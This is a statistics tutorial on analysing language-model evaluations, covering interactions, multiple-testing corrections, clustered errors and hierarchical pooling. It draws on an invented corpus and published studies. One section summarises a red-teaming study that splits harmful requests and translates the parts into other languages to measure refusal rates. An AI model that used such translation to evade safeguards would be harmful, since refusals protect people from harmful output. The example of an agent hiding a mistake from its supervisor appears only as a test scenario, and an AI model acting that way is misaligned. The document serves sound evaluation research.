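*Interaction analyses* (Baranger, 2019) gives a rule that looks more lenient than Gelman's, mostly because it uses different units. It requires four times the sample for an interaction half the size of the main effect, and 16 times for one a quarter of the size. Baranger measures effects as correlations. On that scale, main effects and interactions have the same standard error in a balanced two-level design, but an interaction of 10 percentage points counts as half as large as a main effect of 10 points. Baranger's quarter-size interaction is therefore the same as Gelman's half-size one.

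A similar change of units explains the claim that factorial designs have equal power for main effects and interactions. This is true if the two have equal coefficients in a regression that codes the levels as −1 and +1. In percentage points, however, the interaction is then twice the main effect, so the factor has its whole effect at one level of the other factor and none at the other level. *Do factorial designs really provide equal power for interactions as main effects?* argues that much smaller interactions are more likely, so a study with ample power for main effects may still need a far larger sample to detect interactions. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives an example with human subjects. Suppose a study of 100 subjects finds an effect, and a second factor reduces that effect by 70%. Detecting the reduction with the same power takes 800 subjects.

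Whether there is an interaction at all also depends on the scale. Length adds 13.3 percentage points in both domains of the corpus, but it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.8 in finance and by 2 in medicine. Logistic regression, the usual model for right-or-wrong scores, works with odds and would estimate a small positive interaction. In a post on Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn discusses an economics paper's point that the sign of an interaction in such a regression need not match the sign of its effect on the outcome. On the percentage scale, adding effects together can predict impossible scores near the ends. In a study of coding prompts, Jadhav and colleagues left the reasoning model o3-mini out of the interaction analysis. It scored 59.8% with no constraints, and each constraint alone added 20 to 30 points, so adding the effects would predict a score above 100%.

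For GPT-4o-mini, all eight combinations of a format, a persona and an urgency message scored lower than the separate effects would predict if added together, but Jadhav and colleagues report no intervals for these shortfalls. Each shortfall is the combined score, minus the three single-constraint scores, plus twice the unconstrained score, so all eight share the same baseline. If the model had solved one more of the 164 problems without constraints, every shortfall would have been 1.2 points smaller. The eight negative figures are therefore weaker evidence than eight independent results would be. The significance tests compared pairs of conditions, including the best single-constraint condition (82.9%) and the worst triple one (73.2%), which gave p = 0.004. Choosing the extremes makes a low p-value more likely, and a difference between two conditions doesn't show that the effects fail to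 add up.

### Interactions in SameFact

Interactions can still be large enough for a moderately sized evaluation to measure. In SameFact, Chen and colleagues defined an agent's sensitivity to a safety fact as how often it carries out the proposed action when the action is safe, minus how often it does so when the action is unsafe. The table shows how sensitivity changed, in percentage points, when the agent could only act or stop, with no third option. The first two columns of figures are differences between the published sensitivities, and the main effect is the average of those two columns.

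| Model | Change at a checkpoint | Change in a natural continuation | Main effect | Interaction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +19.1 | +7.0 | +13.1 | +12.1 (7.4 to 16.8) |
| Mistral | +9.7 | −18.3 | −4.3 | +28.0 (22.8 to 33.4) |
| Gemma | +3.1 | −15.8 | −6.3 | +18.9 (14.3 to 23.6) |
| GLM | +10.4 | −3.0 | +3.7 | +13.4 (9.1 to 17.9) |
| DeepSeek | +8.3 | +32.4 | +20.4 | −24.1 (−27.9 to −20.4) |
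| MiniMax | +7.7 | −8.5 | −0.4 | +16.1 (10.4 to 21.6) |

The main effect of removing the third option is almost zero for MiniMax, with an interval of −3.1 to 2.3, because the removal raised sensitivity at a checkpoint and lowered it by about as much in a natural continuation. In four of the six models, the estimated change reverses direction between the two framings, so a main effect alone would be misleading.

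These intervals extend only about four to six points on either side, compared with 32 in the invented corpus. They are narrower because SameFact has more items and uses every pair in all four conditions, which largely cancels out differences in difficulty between pairs. Interaction intervals are still about 1.9 times as wide on average as those for main effects, close to what the theory predicts. Gelman's assumption about size fits poorly, since the interaction was larger than either main effect in four of the six models.

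The other main effect is framing. Presenting the decision as a checkpoint raised sensitivity in all six models, by 8.4 to 29.3 points, and all six intervals exclude zero. The size of the effect differs between models. Chen and colleagues tested whether it was equal and obtained a chi-square of 107 on 5 degrees of freedom, where anything above 11 would be significant. Inferring from the six significant results that the effect is the same in every model would be another version of Gelman and Stern's error. Chen and colleagues also caution that the checkpoint condition combined several instructions, including a statement that no further turn would follow, so the effect can be attributed only to the whole set and not to a particular wording.

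### Correcting for many tests

If an evaluator tests eight cells and the model guesses in all of them, the probability of at least one false finding is $1-0.95^8$, or 34%, when each test has a false-positive rate of exactly 5%. With 15 items, the rule that counts 12 or more correct (or 3 or fewer) as a finding has a false-positive rate of 3.5%, so the probability falls to 25%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each cell has to reach p < 0.00625. A cell then needs 14 correct answers out of 15 instead of 12, because guessing has a 0.74% chance of producing a result at least as extreme as 13. (13 would pass under the normal approximation behind the Wilson interval, because the approximation understates such small probabilities.) No cell in the corpus reaches 14. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would reach 14 in a given cell only 3.5% of the time, and one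 with 90% accuracy only 55% of the time.

Several methods are less strict but still keep the probability of any false finding to 5%:

- Šidák's correction uses the exact formula for independent tests, $1-(1-0.05)^{1/8}=0.0064$, where Bonferroni has 0.00625. It also yields simultaneous intervals, which all contain their true values in 95% of repeated samples. For eight cells, each interval then needs 99.4% coverage.
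- Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, and it stops at the first failure. It never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni and doesn't require independence.
- Shaffer's method improves on Holm when the tests compare pairs of conditions. If A, B and C are not all equal, at most one of the three pairs can be equal. Once the first test has found a difference, the second can therefore use the full 0.05, where Holm would use 0.025.
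- The Romano-Wolf method resamples the items, finds the largest test statistic in each resample, and sets the bar from the distribution of these maxima. It then repeats the process for the tests that remain. When tests share items, their errors tend to move together, so the maximum is less extreme than Bonferroni assumes and the bar is lower.

No cell in the corpus would be significant under any of these methods. The smallest p-value, 0.0074, fails the first step of Holm's method, and Romano-Wolf doesn't help because the cells contain different items and so their tests aren't correlated.

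The choice of correction matters more when every condition uses the same items. Arawjo notes that Bonferroni is then too conservative, and that a grid of eight models and five prompts produces 780 pairwise comparisons. Based on simulations, the evalstats package uses Šidák for simultaneous intervals at every sample size and either Shaffer or Romano-Wolf for p-values. Romano-Wolf performed well, but Arawjo recommends it only with at least 30 items because it is unstable with fewer. These recommendations apply to repeated measurements on the same items. Arawjo has not yet validated the package's pairwise intervals for designs like the invented corpus, in which each cell has its own items.

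### How the choice of tests changes a verdict

The safety evaluation in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much can depend on the correction. It divided harmful requests into an instruction, such as "write a script", and the harmful operation that the instruction concerns. Each part was independently put into English, Chinese or Spanish, giving nine versions of each request, and the analysis covered 190 requests. An LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs, labelled each response as a refusal or not.

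Before collecting the main data, the study fixed six comparisons for two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek. Four were "swaps", which compare translating only the instruction with translating only the operation into the same language. The other two compared each model's Spanish swap with its Chinese one. In three of the four swaps, the model refused about 5.3 percentage points more often when only the instruction was translated, and the unadjusted 95% intervals exclude zero. The p-values were 0.013, 0.013 and 0.021, but none was significant after Holm's correction. Because another comparison had the smallest of the six p-values, the lowest swap p-value had to be below 0.05/5 = 0.01, and it was slightly above that.

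When a second LLM judge scored the same responses, the estimates for these swaps moved by about half a point at most. The two Spanish swaps now passed, although the evidence about the size of the effect had hardly changed.

The choice of family, the set of tests that a correction covers, had just as much influence. When Zhou and colleagues also applied Holm to all 46 tests they had run on refusals, the corrected p-values for the swaps rose from 0.065 to more than 0.4. The two Spanish swaps were significant in the same 46 tests under the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported rather than the probability of any false finding. An evaluator who chose the family and the method after seeing the results could get either answer, so it helps that Zhou and colleagues named their six comparisons in advance.

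The 46 tests included eight interactions between the languages of the two parts. One was still significant after Holm's correction (corrected p = 0.016). It was in DeepSeek, where putting a second part into Spanish reduced refusals less than putting the first had. The interaction was 4.7 points (interval 2.1 to 7.9). For the other seven, the data don't show whether the effects simply add up.

The two models also appeared to differ. DeepSeek's Spanish swap exceeded its Chinese swap by 5.8 points, a difference that remained significant even after the 46-test correction, while Gemini's corresponding difference was zero. Separate results for each model do not test whether the models differ, so Zhou and colleagues estimated how much this gap differed between them, using the 185 requests that both had completed. The estimate was 5.9 points, with an interval of −0.5 to 12.4, and they concluded that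 the data did not establish a difference between the models.

### One planned contrast

The simplest way to avoid a correction is to ask fewer questions. In the invented corpus, one test is enough to assess whether the model recognises deception across this mix of conditions, and 84 correct answers out of 120 give p < 0.0001. None of eight separate tests is significant after a Bonferroni correction.

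A single contrast can also detect a pattern that the homogeneity test misses. With equal cells, the chi-square of 5.7 splits into seven parts, one for each main effect and interaction. Length and stakes contribute 2.5 each, domain contributes 0.6 and the four interactions contribute nothing. The homogeneity test covers all seven parts, and including the interactions reduces its power to detect the main effects. If the researchers had predicted that both length and high stakes would help, they could have compared the 30 long, high-stakes items with the 30 short, low-stakes ones. The model got 25 of the first group and 17 of the second right, a difference of 27 percentage points with an interval of about 4 to 49, and Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.047.

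This contrast counts as evidence only if it was predicted before the results were seen, because anyone who looks at the table can see which contrast will be largest. For a contrast chosen afterwards, Scheffé's method requires a chi-square above 14.1, the same threshold as the homogeneity test, and this contrast has a chi-square of 5.1.

### Running only some of the combinations

Evaluators who can't add items can make cells larger by using a fractional factorial design, which tests only a balanced selection of the combinations. In the corpus, the researchers could keep four of the eight cells: long medicine with high stakes, long finance with low stakes, short medicine with low stakes and short finance with high stakes. Each would have 30 items and need 21 correct answers to beat chance. With a true accuracy of 70%, the power in each cell would rise from 30% to 59%. Every main effect would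 still compare 60 items with 60.

With only these four cells, some effects cannot be distinguished from each other, which statisticians call aliasing. The two long cells are medicine with high stakes and finance with low stakes, so the estimated effect of length includes half the interaction between domain and stakes. A 13-point effect could mean that length matters, or that length does nothing and domain and stakes have an interaction of 27 points. Adding more items to the same four cells would not distinguish these explanations.

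Running only half the combinations sacrifices less when there are more factors. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to the training or architecture of a small language model, running 16 of the 32 possible combinations twice each. In this design, no main effect or two-way interaction is mixed with another. Each is mixed only with interactions of three or four factors, which researchers often assume to be small. The gains mostly added up, although six of the ten two-way interactions exceeded a margin corrected for 15 comparisons. Running half the combinations suits an evaluator who wants to find the few factors that matter among many candidates. It is a poor choice for a safety evaluation that looks for dangerous combinations of three two-level factors, because half the combinations would go untested and every two-way interaction would be mixed with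 a main effect.

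## Items that share a scenario and repeated runs

The calculations so far have treated the 120 items of the invented corpus as independent. Suppose instead that the researchers devised only 15 scenarios, such as an agent that hides a mistake from its supervisor, and wrote each one in eight versions, one for each cell. Each cell still has 15 items, and the counts of correct answers are the same as before.

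The intervals for single cells don't change, because no cell contains two versions of the same scenario. The interval for the overall score gets wider, and the intervals for main effects get narrower.

### The overall score

Some scenarios are easier than others, so a model that gets one version of a scenario right is more likely to get the other versions right. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures this as the share of variance in scores that comes from differences between scenarios. It equals the correlation between scores on two versions of the same scenario. With an accuracy of 70% and $\rho=0.3$, the model gets two versions of a scenario both right or both wrong 71% of the time, compared with 58% for two unrelated items.

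Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single score, $n$ the number of items and $m$ the number of versions of each scenario. Each item shares its scenario with $m-1$ others, and its score has a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ with each of theirs. The variance of the overall score is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[n\sigma^2+n(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big[1+(m-1)\rho\Big].$$

The factor in the last pair of brackets is the design effect. With $m=8$ and $\rho=0.3$ it is 3.1, so the 120 items carry about as much information as 39 independent ones. Under the normal approximation, the interval for the overall score widens from 62%–78% to 56%–84%. The Wilson formula with 39 items gives 54%–82%. The model still beats chance, but the margin is less certain.

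### Clustered standard errors

Researchers don't need to know $\rho$ in advance. A clustered standard error estimates the effect of shared scenarios from the scores themselves. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, introduced this method from the social sciences to the evaluation of language models. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score on item $i$ of scenario $c$ and $\bar s$ is the overall score, then

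$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds up one scenario's deviations from the overall score. If scenarios make no difference, these deviations tend to cancel. In an easy scenario most of them are positive, so their sum is large, and squaring it makes it larger. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* recommends clustering on the unit of randomisation (whatever the researchers drew independently), which in this corpus is the scenario.

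The correction can be large. Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times the ordinary one. MGSM is closest to the corpus in design, because it repeats each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. Its ratio was 1.88, which implies a design effect of 3.5 and a $\rho$ of about 0.28.

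These benchmarks have hundreds of clusters. With 15, the formula estimates the spread between scenarios from only 15 totals, and the estimate tends to be too low because the formula measures deviations from the sample's own average. The usual multiplier of 1.96 does not account for the uncertainty in this estimate. Even if the scenario totals were normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value about 92% of the time with 15 scenarios and 85% with five. If the model happened to get the same number of versions right in every scenario, the standard error would be zero.

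A simple fix is to multiply the standard error by $\sqrt{15/14}$ and replace 1.96 with 2.14, the value from the t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom. If the corrected standard error is 7.4 points, its value when $\rho=0.3$, the interval for the overall score becomes 54% to 86%.

Bowyer and colleagues used simulations to test both intervals for independent items and clustered standard errors. In the clustered simulations, they gave each cluster its own accuracy, scattered around the overall accuracy that the intervals should contain. On small tests, neither the ordinary normal-approximation interval nor the clustered one reached its nominal coverage. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters explicitly did so at every sample size. It draws many pairs of candidate values for the overall accuracy and the spread between clusters, then weights each pair by how probable the observed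 scores would be if those values were true.

The simulation was a hard test for the other methods. In its model, $\rho$ averages about 0.6, and only about a tenth of the simulated values are below 0.3. The Bayesian method also had the advantage of assuming the same distributions that generated the data, and the comparison left out the correction that uses the t distribution. The simulation gives good reason to distrust an uncorrected clustered interval from a small evaluation, but it doesn't show that a Bayesian model is necessary. Multilevel models, which the next section covers, take a similar approach to the Bayesian method.

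### Why comparisons become more precise

Sharing scenarios makes the estimate of the main effect of length more precise. Each scenario has four long versions and four short ones, so an easy scenario raises both scores by about the same amount, which cancels in the difference. Only the variance within scenarios is left, which is $1-\rho$ of the total. With $\rho = 0.3$, the standard error is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.7}$, and the margin on the main effect falls from about ±16 points to ±14.

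| $\rho$ | Equivalent independent items | Interval for the overall score | Margin on the effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 62% to 78% | ±16 points |
| 0.1 | 71 | 59% to 81% | ±15 points |
| 0.3 | 39 | 56% to 84% | ±14 points |
| 0.6 | 23 | 51% to 89% | ±10 points |

The margin for the interaction between length and domain also falls, from ±32 points to ±27, because each scenario supplies all four combinations. The same cancellation narrowed the intervals in SameFact.

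This works only for factors that vary within a scenario. Suppose a story about a loan makes no sense in a hospital, so the researchers write 15 finance scenarios and 15 medical ones, each in four versions. Comparing the domains then also means comparing different scenarios, so a design effect of $1+3\times0.3=1.9$ applies. The margin on the effect of domain grows from ±16 points to ±23, while the margins for length and stakes still shrink to ±14.

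The gain also depends on length having a similar effect in every scenario. If extra length helps in some scenarios and hurts in others, those differences don't cancel. A safer method is to calculate the difference between the long and short scores for each scenario and treat the 15 differences as the data. This allows for varying effects, and the t distribution then gives a margin of about ±15 points even if the effects are all equal.

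### Pairs and McNemar's test

The same logic applies to a pair of items that differ in only one factor. The corpus contains 60 pairs that share a scenario, domain and stakes, with one long item and one short item. The model got 46 long items and 38 short items right, as before, but now we can also see which ones go together. One invented set of counts, with a correlation of about 0.3, is this:

| | Short version right | Short version wrong |
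|---|---|---|
| Long version right | 33 | 13 |
| Long version wrong | 5 | 9 |

In 42 pairs the model got both versions right or both wrong, so these pairs give no evidence about which length is easier. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 18, the discordant pairs. If length makes no difference, each of these is equally likely to favour either version, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 5, in either direction, would occur 9.6% of the time (p = 0.096). A test that ignores the pairing gives p = 0.11.

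The exact test is conservative because the count can take only whole-number values. A variant, the mid-p test, counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives p = 0.064. Arawjo chose it as the default for paired right-or-wrong scores in evalstats. Wilcoxon's test had slightly more power in the simulations, but its results conflicted with the package's confidence intervals about three times as often.

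McNemar's test needs enough discordant pairs. With five, the exact p-value can't fall below 0.0625, even if all five favour the same version. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but here each scenario supplies four. This matters little if length has the same effect in every scenario. If the effect varies, it is better to test the 15 scenario differences.

Evaluators usually want an interval for the difference as well. The ordinary paired interval applies the normal approximation to the differences and has the same weakness as the Wald interval. If the model gives the same result on both members of all 15 pairs, the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues simulated two models answering the same questions, with scores that were usually positively correlated, and found that all the non-Bayesian intervals they tried fell well short of their nominal coverage on small samples.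 They recommended a Bayesian interval that estimates the correlation along with the two accuracies.

Arawjo later compared this Bayesian interval with one that Bonett and Price had published in 2012. The Bonett-Price interval adds one imaginary pair to each kind of discordant pair. With $b$ pairs in favour of the long version and $c$ in favour of the short one, out of $n$ pairs, let $\tilde b=(b+1)/(n+2)$ and $\tilde c=(c+1)/(n+2)$. The interval is

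$$(\tilde b-\tilde c)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde b+\tilde c-(\tilde b-\tilde c)^2}{n+2}}.$$

For the 60 pairs above, the interval runs from −1 to 27 points. For 15 pairs with no disagreements, it runs from −16 to 16 points instead of shrinking to zero width.

| Simulated paired right-or-wrong scores | Bonett-Price | Paired Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| Worst coverage in any scenario | 91.7% | 89.0% |
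| False-positive rate | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Power | 20.4% | 24.4% |

Bonett-Price is the safer choice and much faster to compute, but it detects fewer real differences. On samples from real benchmark results, the two methods scored almost the same on a measure that combines coverage and width. Arawjo also found that no bootstrap interval for paired right-or-wrong scores reached its nominal coverage, even with 100 items.

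A paired test can look convincing even when its outcome depends heavily on the run. In a pilot for their translation study, Zhou and colleagues ran each prompt twice and counted a response as unsafe if either run was unsafe. In one group of 53 requests to Gemini, nine pairs were discordant. Eight of these were unsafe only when the harmful operation, and not the instruction, was in the other language (exact p = 0.039), which gives a gap of 13 percentage points. In a second group of 38 requests, the gap was zero. When only the first run was counted, the gap was 6 points in the first group and 8 in the second, so the apparent contrast between the groups reversed.

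### Another run or another item

Repeated runs average out the randomness in a model's answers. They add nothing to the range of items. Let $V$ be the data variance (between items) and $W$ the prediction variance (between runs) from the first section. If the model answers each of $n$ independent items $K$ times, the variance of the overall score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V+\frac{W}{K}\right).$$

More runs reduce only the second term, while more items reduce both.

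The split of variance between the two terms has to be measured. Arawjo ran six models five times on nine benchmarks and found a median intraclass correlation of about 0.75 between runs on the same item. At 70% accuracy, the total variance in the corpus is 0.21, so this correlation would make $V$ about 0.158 and $W$ about 0.053. The margins below again treat the 120 items as independent.

| Items | Runs per item | Answers | Margin on the overall score |
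|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | 120 | ±8.2 points |
| 120 | 2 | 240 | ±7.7 points |
| 120 | 10 | 1,200 | ±7.2 points |
| 240 | 1 | 240 | ±5.8 points |

Rerunning the 120 items more times could not reduce the margin below ±7.1 points, and 160 items answered once would give that same margin. An evaluator who mistook the 1,200 answers for independent items would report ±2.6 points. Averaging the runs for each item first, then calculating the standard error from the 120 averages, avoids this mistake.

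Whether a new item is the better purchase depends on its cost. With this split, running all 120 items a second time improves precision as much as adding 17 new items. The second run is therefore cheaper only if writing and labelling an item costs more than six times as much as one run. More generally, the best number of runs per item is about

$$K=\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of an item}}{\text{cost of a run}}\times\frac{W}{V}},$$

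where the cost of an item excludes its runs. If an item costs 48 times as much as a run, the answer is four runs. Expert labels for long transcripts could easily make items that expensive. For agents, a single run is often the main expense, and new items are then usually the better choice.

A new item should also come from a new scenario if possible. With $\rho=0.3$, adding more versions of the same 15 scenarios could not reduce the margin on the overall score below about ±13 points, however many were added. Thirty scenarios in four versions each would reduce it to ±11 with the same total number of items.

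Runs are worth more when two models answer the same items, because pairing has already removed much of the variance between items. Miller gives an example with 198 questions of evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' underlying accuracies. Going from one run per question to ten reduces the smallest difference that the evaluation can detect with 80% power from 12.9 points to 6.8. (The paper has 13.2 and 7.5, because it puts one variance at 1/9 where its own formula gives 1/12.)

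Repeated runs are also valuable when the question is about individual items. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* aimed to find which harmful prompts were especially dangerous in which languages, so it needed a reliable safety rate for each prompt in each language. It settled on ten runs per prompt after simulating models whose safety depended on a single underlying trait. In those simulations, the main pattern in the data accounted for only 24% of the variance with one run per prompt, but 73% with ten.

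Miller advises against reducing the noise between runs by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In an example with true-or-false questions of evenly spread difficulty, setting the temperature to zero removes the variance between runs but triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is unchanged, and reruns can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score. If the model answers with a single word and no prior reasoning, evaluators can instead record the probability it assigns to the right answer, which is equivalent to averaging the scores from endless runs of the item.

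It isn't always clear which variance published error bars include. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites Anthropic benchmark results whose error bars came from "bootstrap sampling within problems" and weren't identified as either standard errors or confidence intervals. Read literally, the phrase means that the runs of each problem were resampled while the set of problems stayed fixed. Such error bars would suit benchmark accuracy but would be too narrow for generalised accuracy.

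## Estimating cells together with hierarchical models

In the weakest cell of the invented corpus, which contains short, low-stakes finance transcripts, the model got 8 of 15 items right, so the estimate of its accuracy from this cell alone is 53%. But the model got 76 of the other 105 items right (72%), and those items test the same skill, so they are also evidence about how well it would do on more items like these 15.

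The separate estimates in the first table of the corpus don't use that evidence, so each cell keeps its own score. Complete pooling gives every cell the overall score of 70%. Partial pooling moves each cell's score part of the way towards the value estimated from the other cells, by an amount that depends on how much the cells seem to differ.

### The model

Partial pooling usually relies on a hierarchical model, also known as a multilevel or mixed model. Let $k_j$ be the number of correct answers in cell $j$ and $p_j$ the true accuracy there. Then

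$$k_j\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(15,\,p_j),\qquad \mathrm{logit}(p_j)=\alpha+\beta_L L_j+\beta_D D_j+\beta_S S_j+d_j,\qquad d_j\sim\mathrm{Normal}(0,\,\tau^2).$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, $\log[p/(1-p)]$. It is 0 for an accuracy of 50% and 0.85 for 70%. Near 70%, a change of 0.1 in the logit corresponds to about two percentage points of accuracy. The overall level is $\alpha$. The next three terms are the effects of length, domain and stakes, with $L_j$, $D_j$ and $S_j$ equal to +½ or −½ depending on the cell. The deviation $d_j$ is whatever the three factors don't explain.

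The standard deviation of these deviations, $\tau$, controls how strongly the estimates are pooled. If $\tau$ is zero, the factors determine a cell's accuracy completely. If $\tau$ is very large, the other cells provide almost no information about this one, and the estimates are separate again. The evaluator estimates $\tau$ from the spread of the scores.

### Shrinkage by hand

The arithmetic is easiest on the percentage scale and without the factor effects, so that every cell deviates from a single overall level. Let $A$ be the variance of the true accuracies and $\sigma^2$ the sampling variance of one cell's score, which is $0.7\times0.3/15=0.014$. The partially pooled estimate is

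$$\tilde p_j=w\,\hat p_j+(1-w)\,\bar p,\qquad w=\frac{A}{A+\sigma^2},$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the cell's own score and $\bar p$ is the overall score.

If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of ten points, $A$ is 0.01 and $w$ is 0.42. The weakest cell then moves from 53% to 63%, and the strongest from 87% to 77%. With 60 items in each cell, $w$ would be 0.74 and the scores would move much less.

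Partial pooling gives more accurate estimates on average. With a true spread of ten points, the typical error is about 12 points for separate estimates, 10 for complete pooling and 8 for partial pooling. Shrinkage also counteracts the overestimation that occurs when an evaluator singles out cells for their high scores.

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know $A$. The observed scores vary both because the cells differ and because each score comes from only 15 items, so their expected variance is $A+\sigma^2$. A simple empirical Bayes method estimates $A$ from the scores themselves by subtracting $\sigma^2$ from their observed variance. The eight scores have a variance of about 0.011, which is less than the 0.014 that sampling alone would produce on average. Since a variance can't be negative, the method sets $A$ to zero. Then $w$ is also zero, and the estimate for every cell is 70%.

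### A spread of zero is only an estimate

This result doesn't show that the cells are equal, and neither does the homogeneity test. The method would return zero in 57% of evaluations of this size if the cells were exactly equal, and in roughly a quarter of them even if the true accuracies had a standard deviation of ten points. A zero therefore favours equal cells over that spread by little more than two to one.

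The rest of the calculation treats the zero as if it were known exactly. The weakest cell therefore gets the pooled score's interval, 61% to 78%, as if the model had answered 120 items in that cell.

Some software adds a penalty that keeps the estimate of $\tau$ away from zero. *Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression* (2022) discusses the default in the R function bglmer, which adds $1.5\log\tau$ to the log-likelihood. In the corpus, this would move the estimate from zero to about 0.4, a spread of almost nine points. The likelihood at 0.4 is still more than half its value at zero, so neither number is a good summary of what the data show about $\tau$.

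### Two priors on the spread

A fully Bayesian analysis gives $\tau$ a prior distribution, updates it with the data, and averages the results over all the values that remain plausible instead of choosing one. The choice of prior matters when there are eight cells.

*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) suggests a uniform prior on the standard deviation, or a prior from the half-t family when there are few groups. A later post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters* (2018), favours a half-normal prior with a scale of 1. This prior is the right-hand half of a normal curve centred on zero, and half of its probability lies below $\tau=0.67$, or about 14 points of accuracy in the corpus. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses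 a scale of 0.1 for several of its standard deviations, which puts half of the prior's probability below a spread of 1.4 points.

The table shows the results of applying both half-normal priors to the corpus, still without factor effects. The figures are approximate and assume a flat prior on the overall level.

| Analysis | Weakest cell (8 of 15) | 95% interval for the weakest cell | Probability that its accuracy is below 50% | Strongest cell (13 of 15) |
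|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 53% | 30% to 75% | 40% | 87% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 66% | 46% to 78% | 5% | 74% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 69.5% | 60% to 78% | under 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Complete pooling | 70% | 61% to 78% | under 0.1% | 70% |

Under the wider prior, the data reduce the median spread from 14 points to about 5 and leave a one-in-five probability that the spread exceeds 10. A uniform prior gives almost the same estimate for the weakest cell. The narrower prior rules out a spread of 10 points in advance, and eight cells of 15 items each provide too little evidence to overturn it. The interval it produces, 60% to 78%, therefore mostly reflects the prior.

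### What larger evaluations gained from pooling

The narrow prior did little harm in the HiBayES examples because the samples were large. In the first, Luettgau and colleagues scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The model is close to the one above. The number of correct answers in each domain is binomial, and the two logits come from a normal distribution whose standard deviation has the half-normal prior with scale 0.1. The estimates were 47% for coding (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%), a gap of almost 1.8 on the logit scale. The prior makes such a gap very improbable, but the data from thousands of items outweighed it.

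Luettgau and colleagues note that their intervals are wider than the standard errors of the ordinary averages, and warn that those standard errors invite overconfidence. But ordinary 95% intervals for these two scores, which extend about two standard errors on either side, would be almost identical to theirs. Their overall score is midway between the two domain scores, whereas an average over all items would be about 78% because most items test reasoning. Either is reasonable, depending on whether the evaluator wants to weight domains or items equally.

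The second example compared the same model with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, and the hierarchical model gave much the same differences as ordinary t-tests. The third used GAIA, with 165 tasks and four models, some of them at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, the models passed either every attempt or none. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted these results better than a plain binomial one.

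Luettgau and colleagues say the framework gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Their small-sample example, GAIA, has only ten attempts per model on each task, but 11,650 attempts in all. They did not test whether the framework recovers known accuracies from small samples, so the example is weak support for using it on 120 items.

They call two models equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's, a decision rule that would be risky in small cells. By that rule, a stratum with 42 of 60 correct (58% to 80%) would be equivalent to a cell with 10 of 15 correct (42% to 85%), although their true accuracies could easily differ by 20 points.

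In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) drew small test sets from large benchmarks, estimated the accuracy of four language models in each subgroup of questions, and compared the estimates with the known accuracy on the full benchmark. They repeated this 1,000 times. Their empirical Bayes formula is the one worked by hand above, except that it pulls each score towards a regression's prediction for that subgroup instead of the overall average. They fitted the regression on one half of the sample and estimated $A$ on the other, because a regression fits its own data too well and would make $A$ look too small.

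Pooled estimates had a mean squared error about 30% lower on average than separate estimates, and their intervals were about 20% narrower. When every subgroup had ten questions, squared error fell by 19% on the median benchmark, which makes the typical error only about a tenth smaller. Most of the nominal 95% intervals had at least 90% coverage. Pooling slightly increased the error on one set of text-generation tasks, where separate estimates were already precise. These benchmarks had between 40 and more than 200 subgroups from which to estimate $A$, while the corpus has eight cells.

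In work for NIST, Keller and colleagues applied generalised linear mixed models, which include the model above, to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The mixed models produced estimates of generalised accuracy similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the simple average had the widest intervals, averaging several trials per question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. NIST's summary gives no single figure for the gain. The method needs more assumptions than the simpler ones and works well only if the evaluator specifies the model correctly.

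The mixed models also estimated how difficult each question was for the 22 language models. Chemistry questions were especially hard, and the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to these estimates.

Sometimes researchers want to measure the spread itself. *DEPART* (2026) fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to results that crossed models, benchmarks and languages, where many combinations of language and benchmark had only one trial. The aim was to find how much of the variation between languages comes from the language itself and how much from its interaction with a particular model or benchmark.

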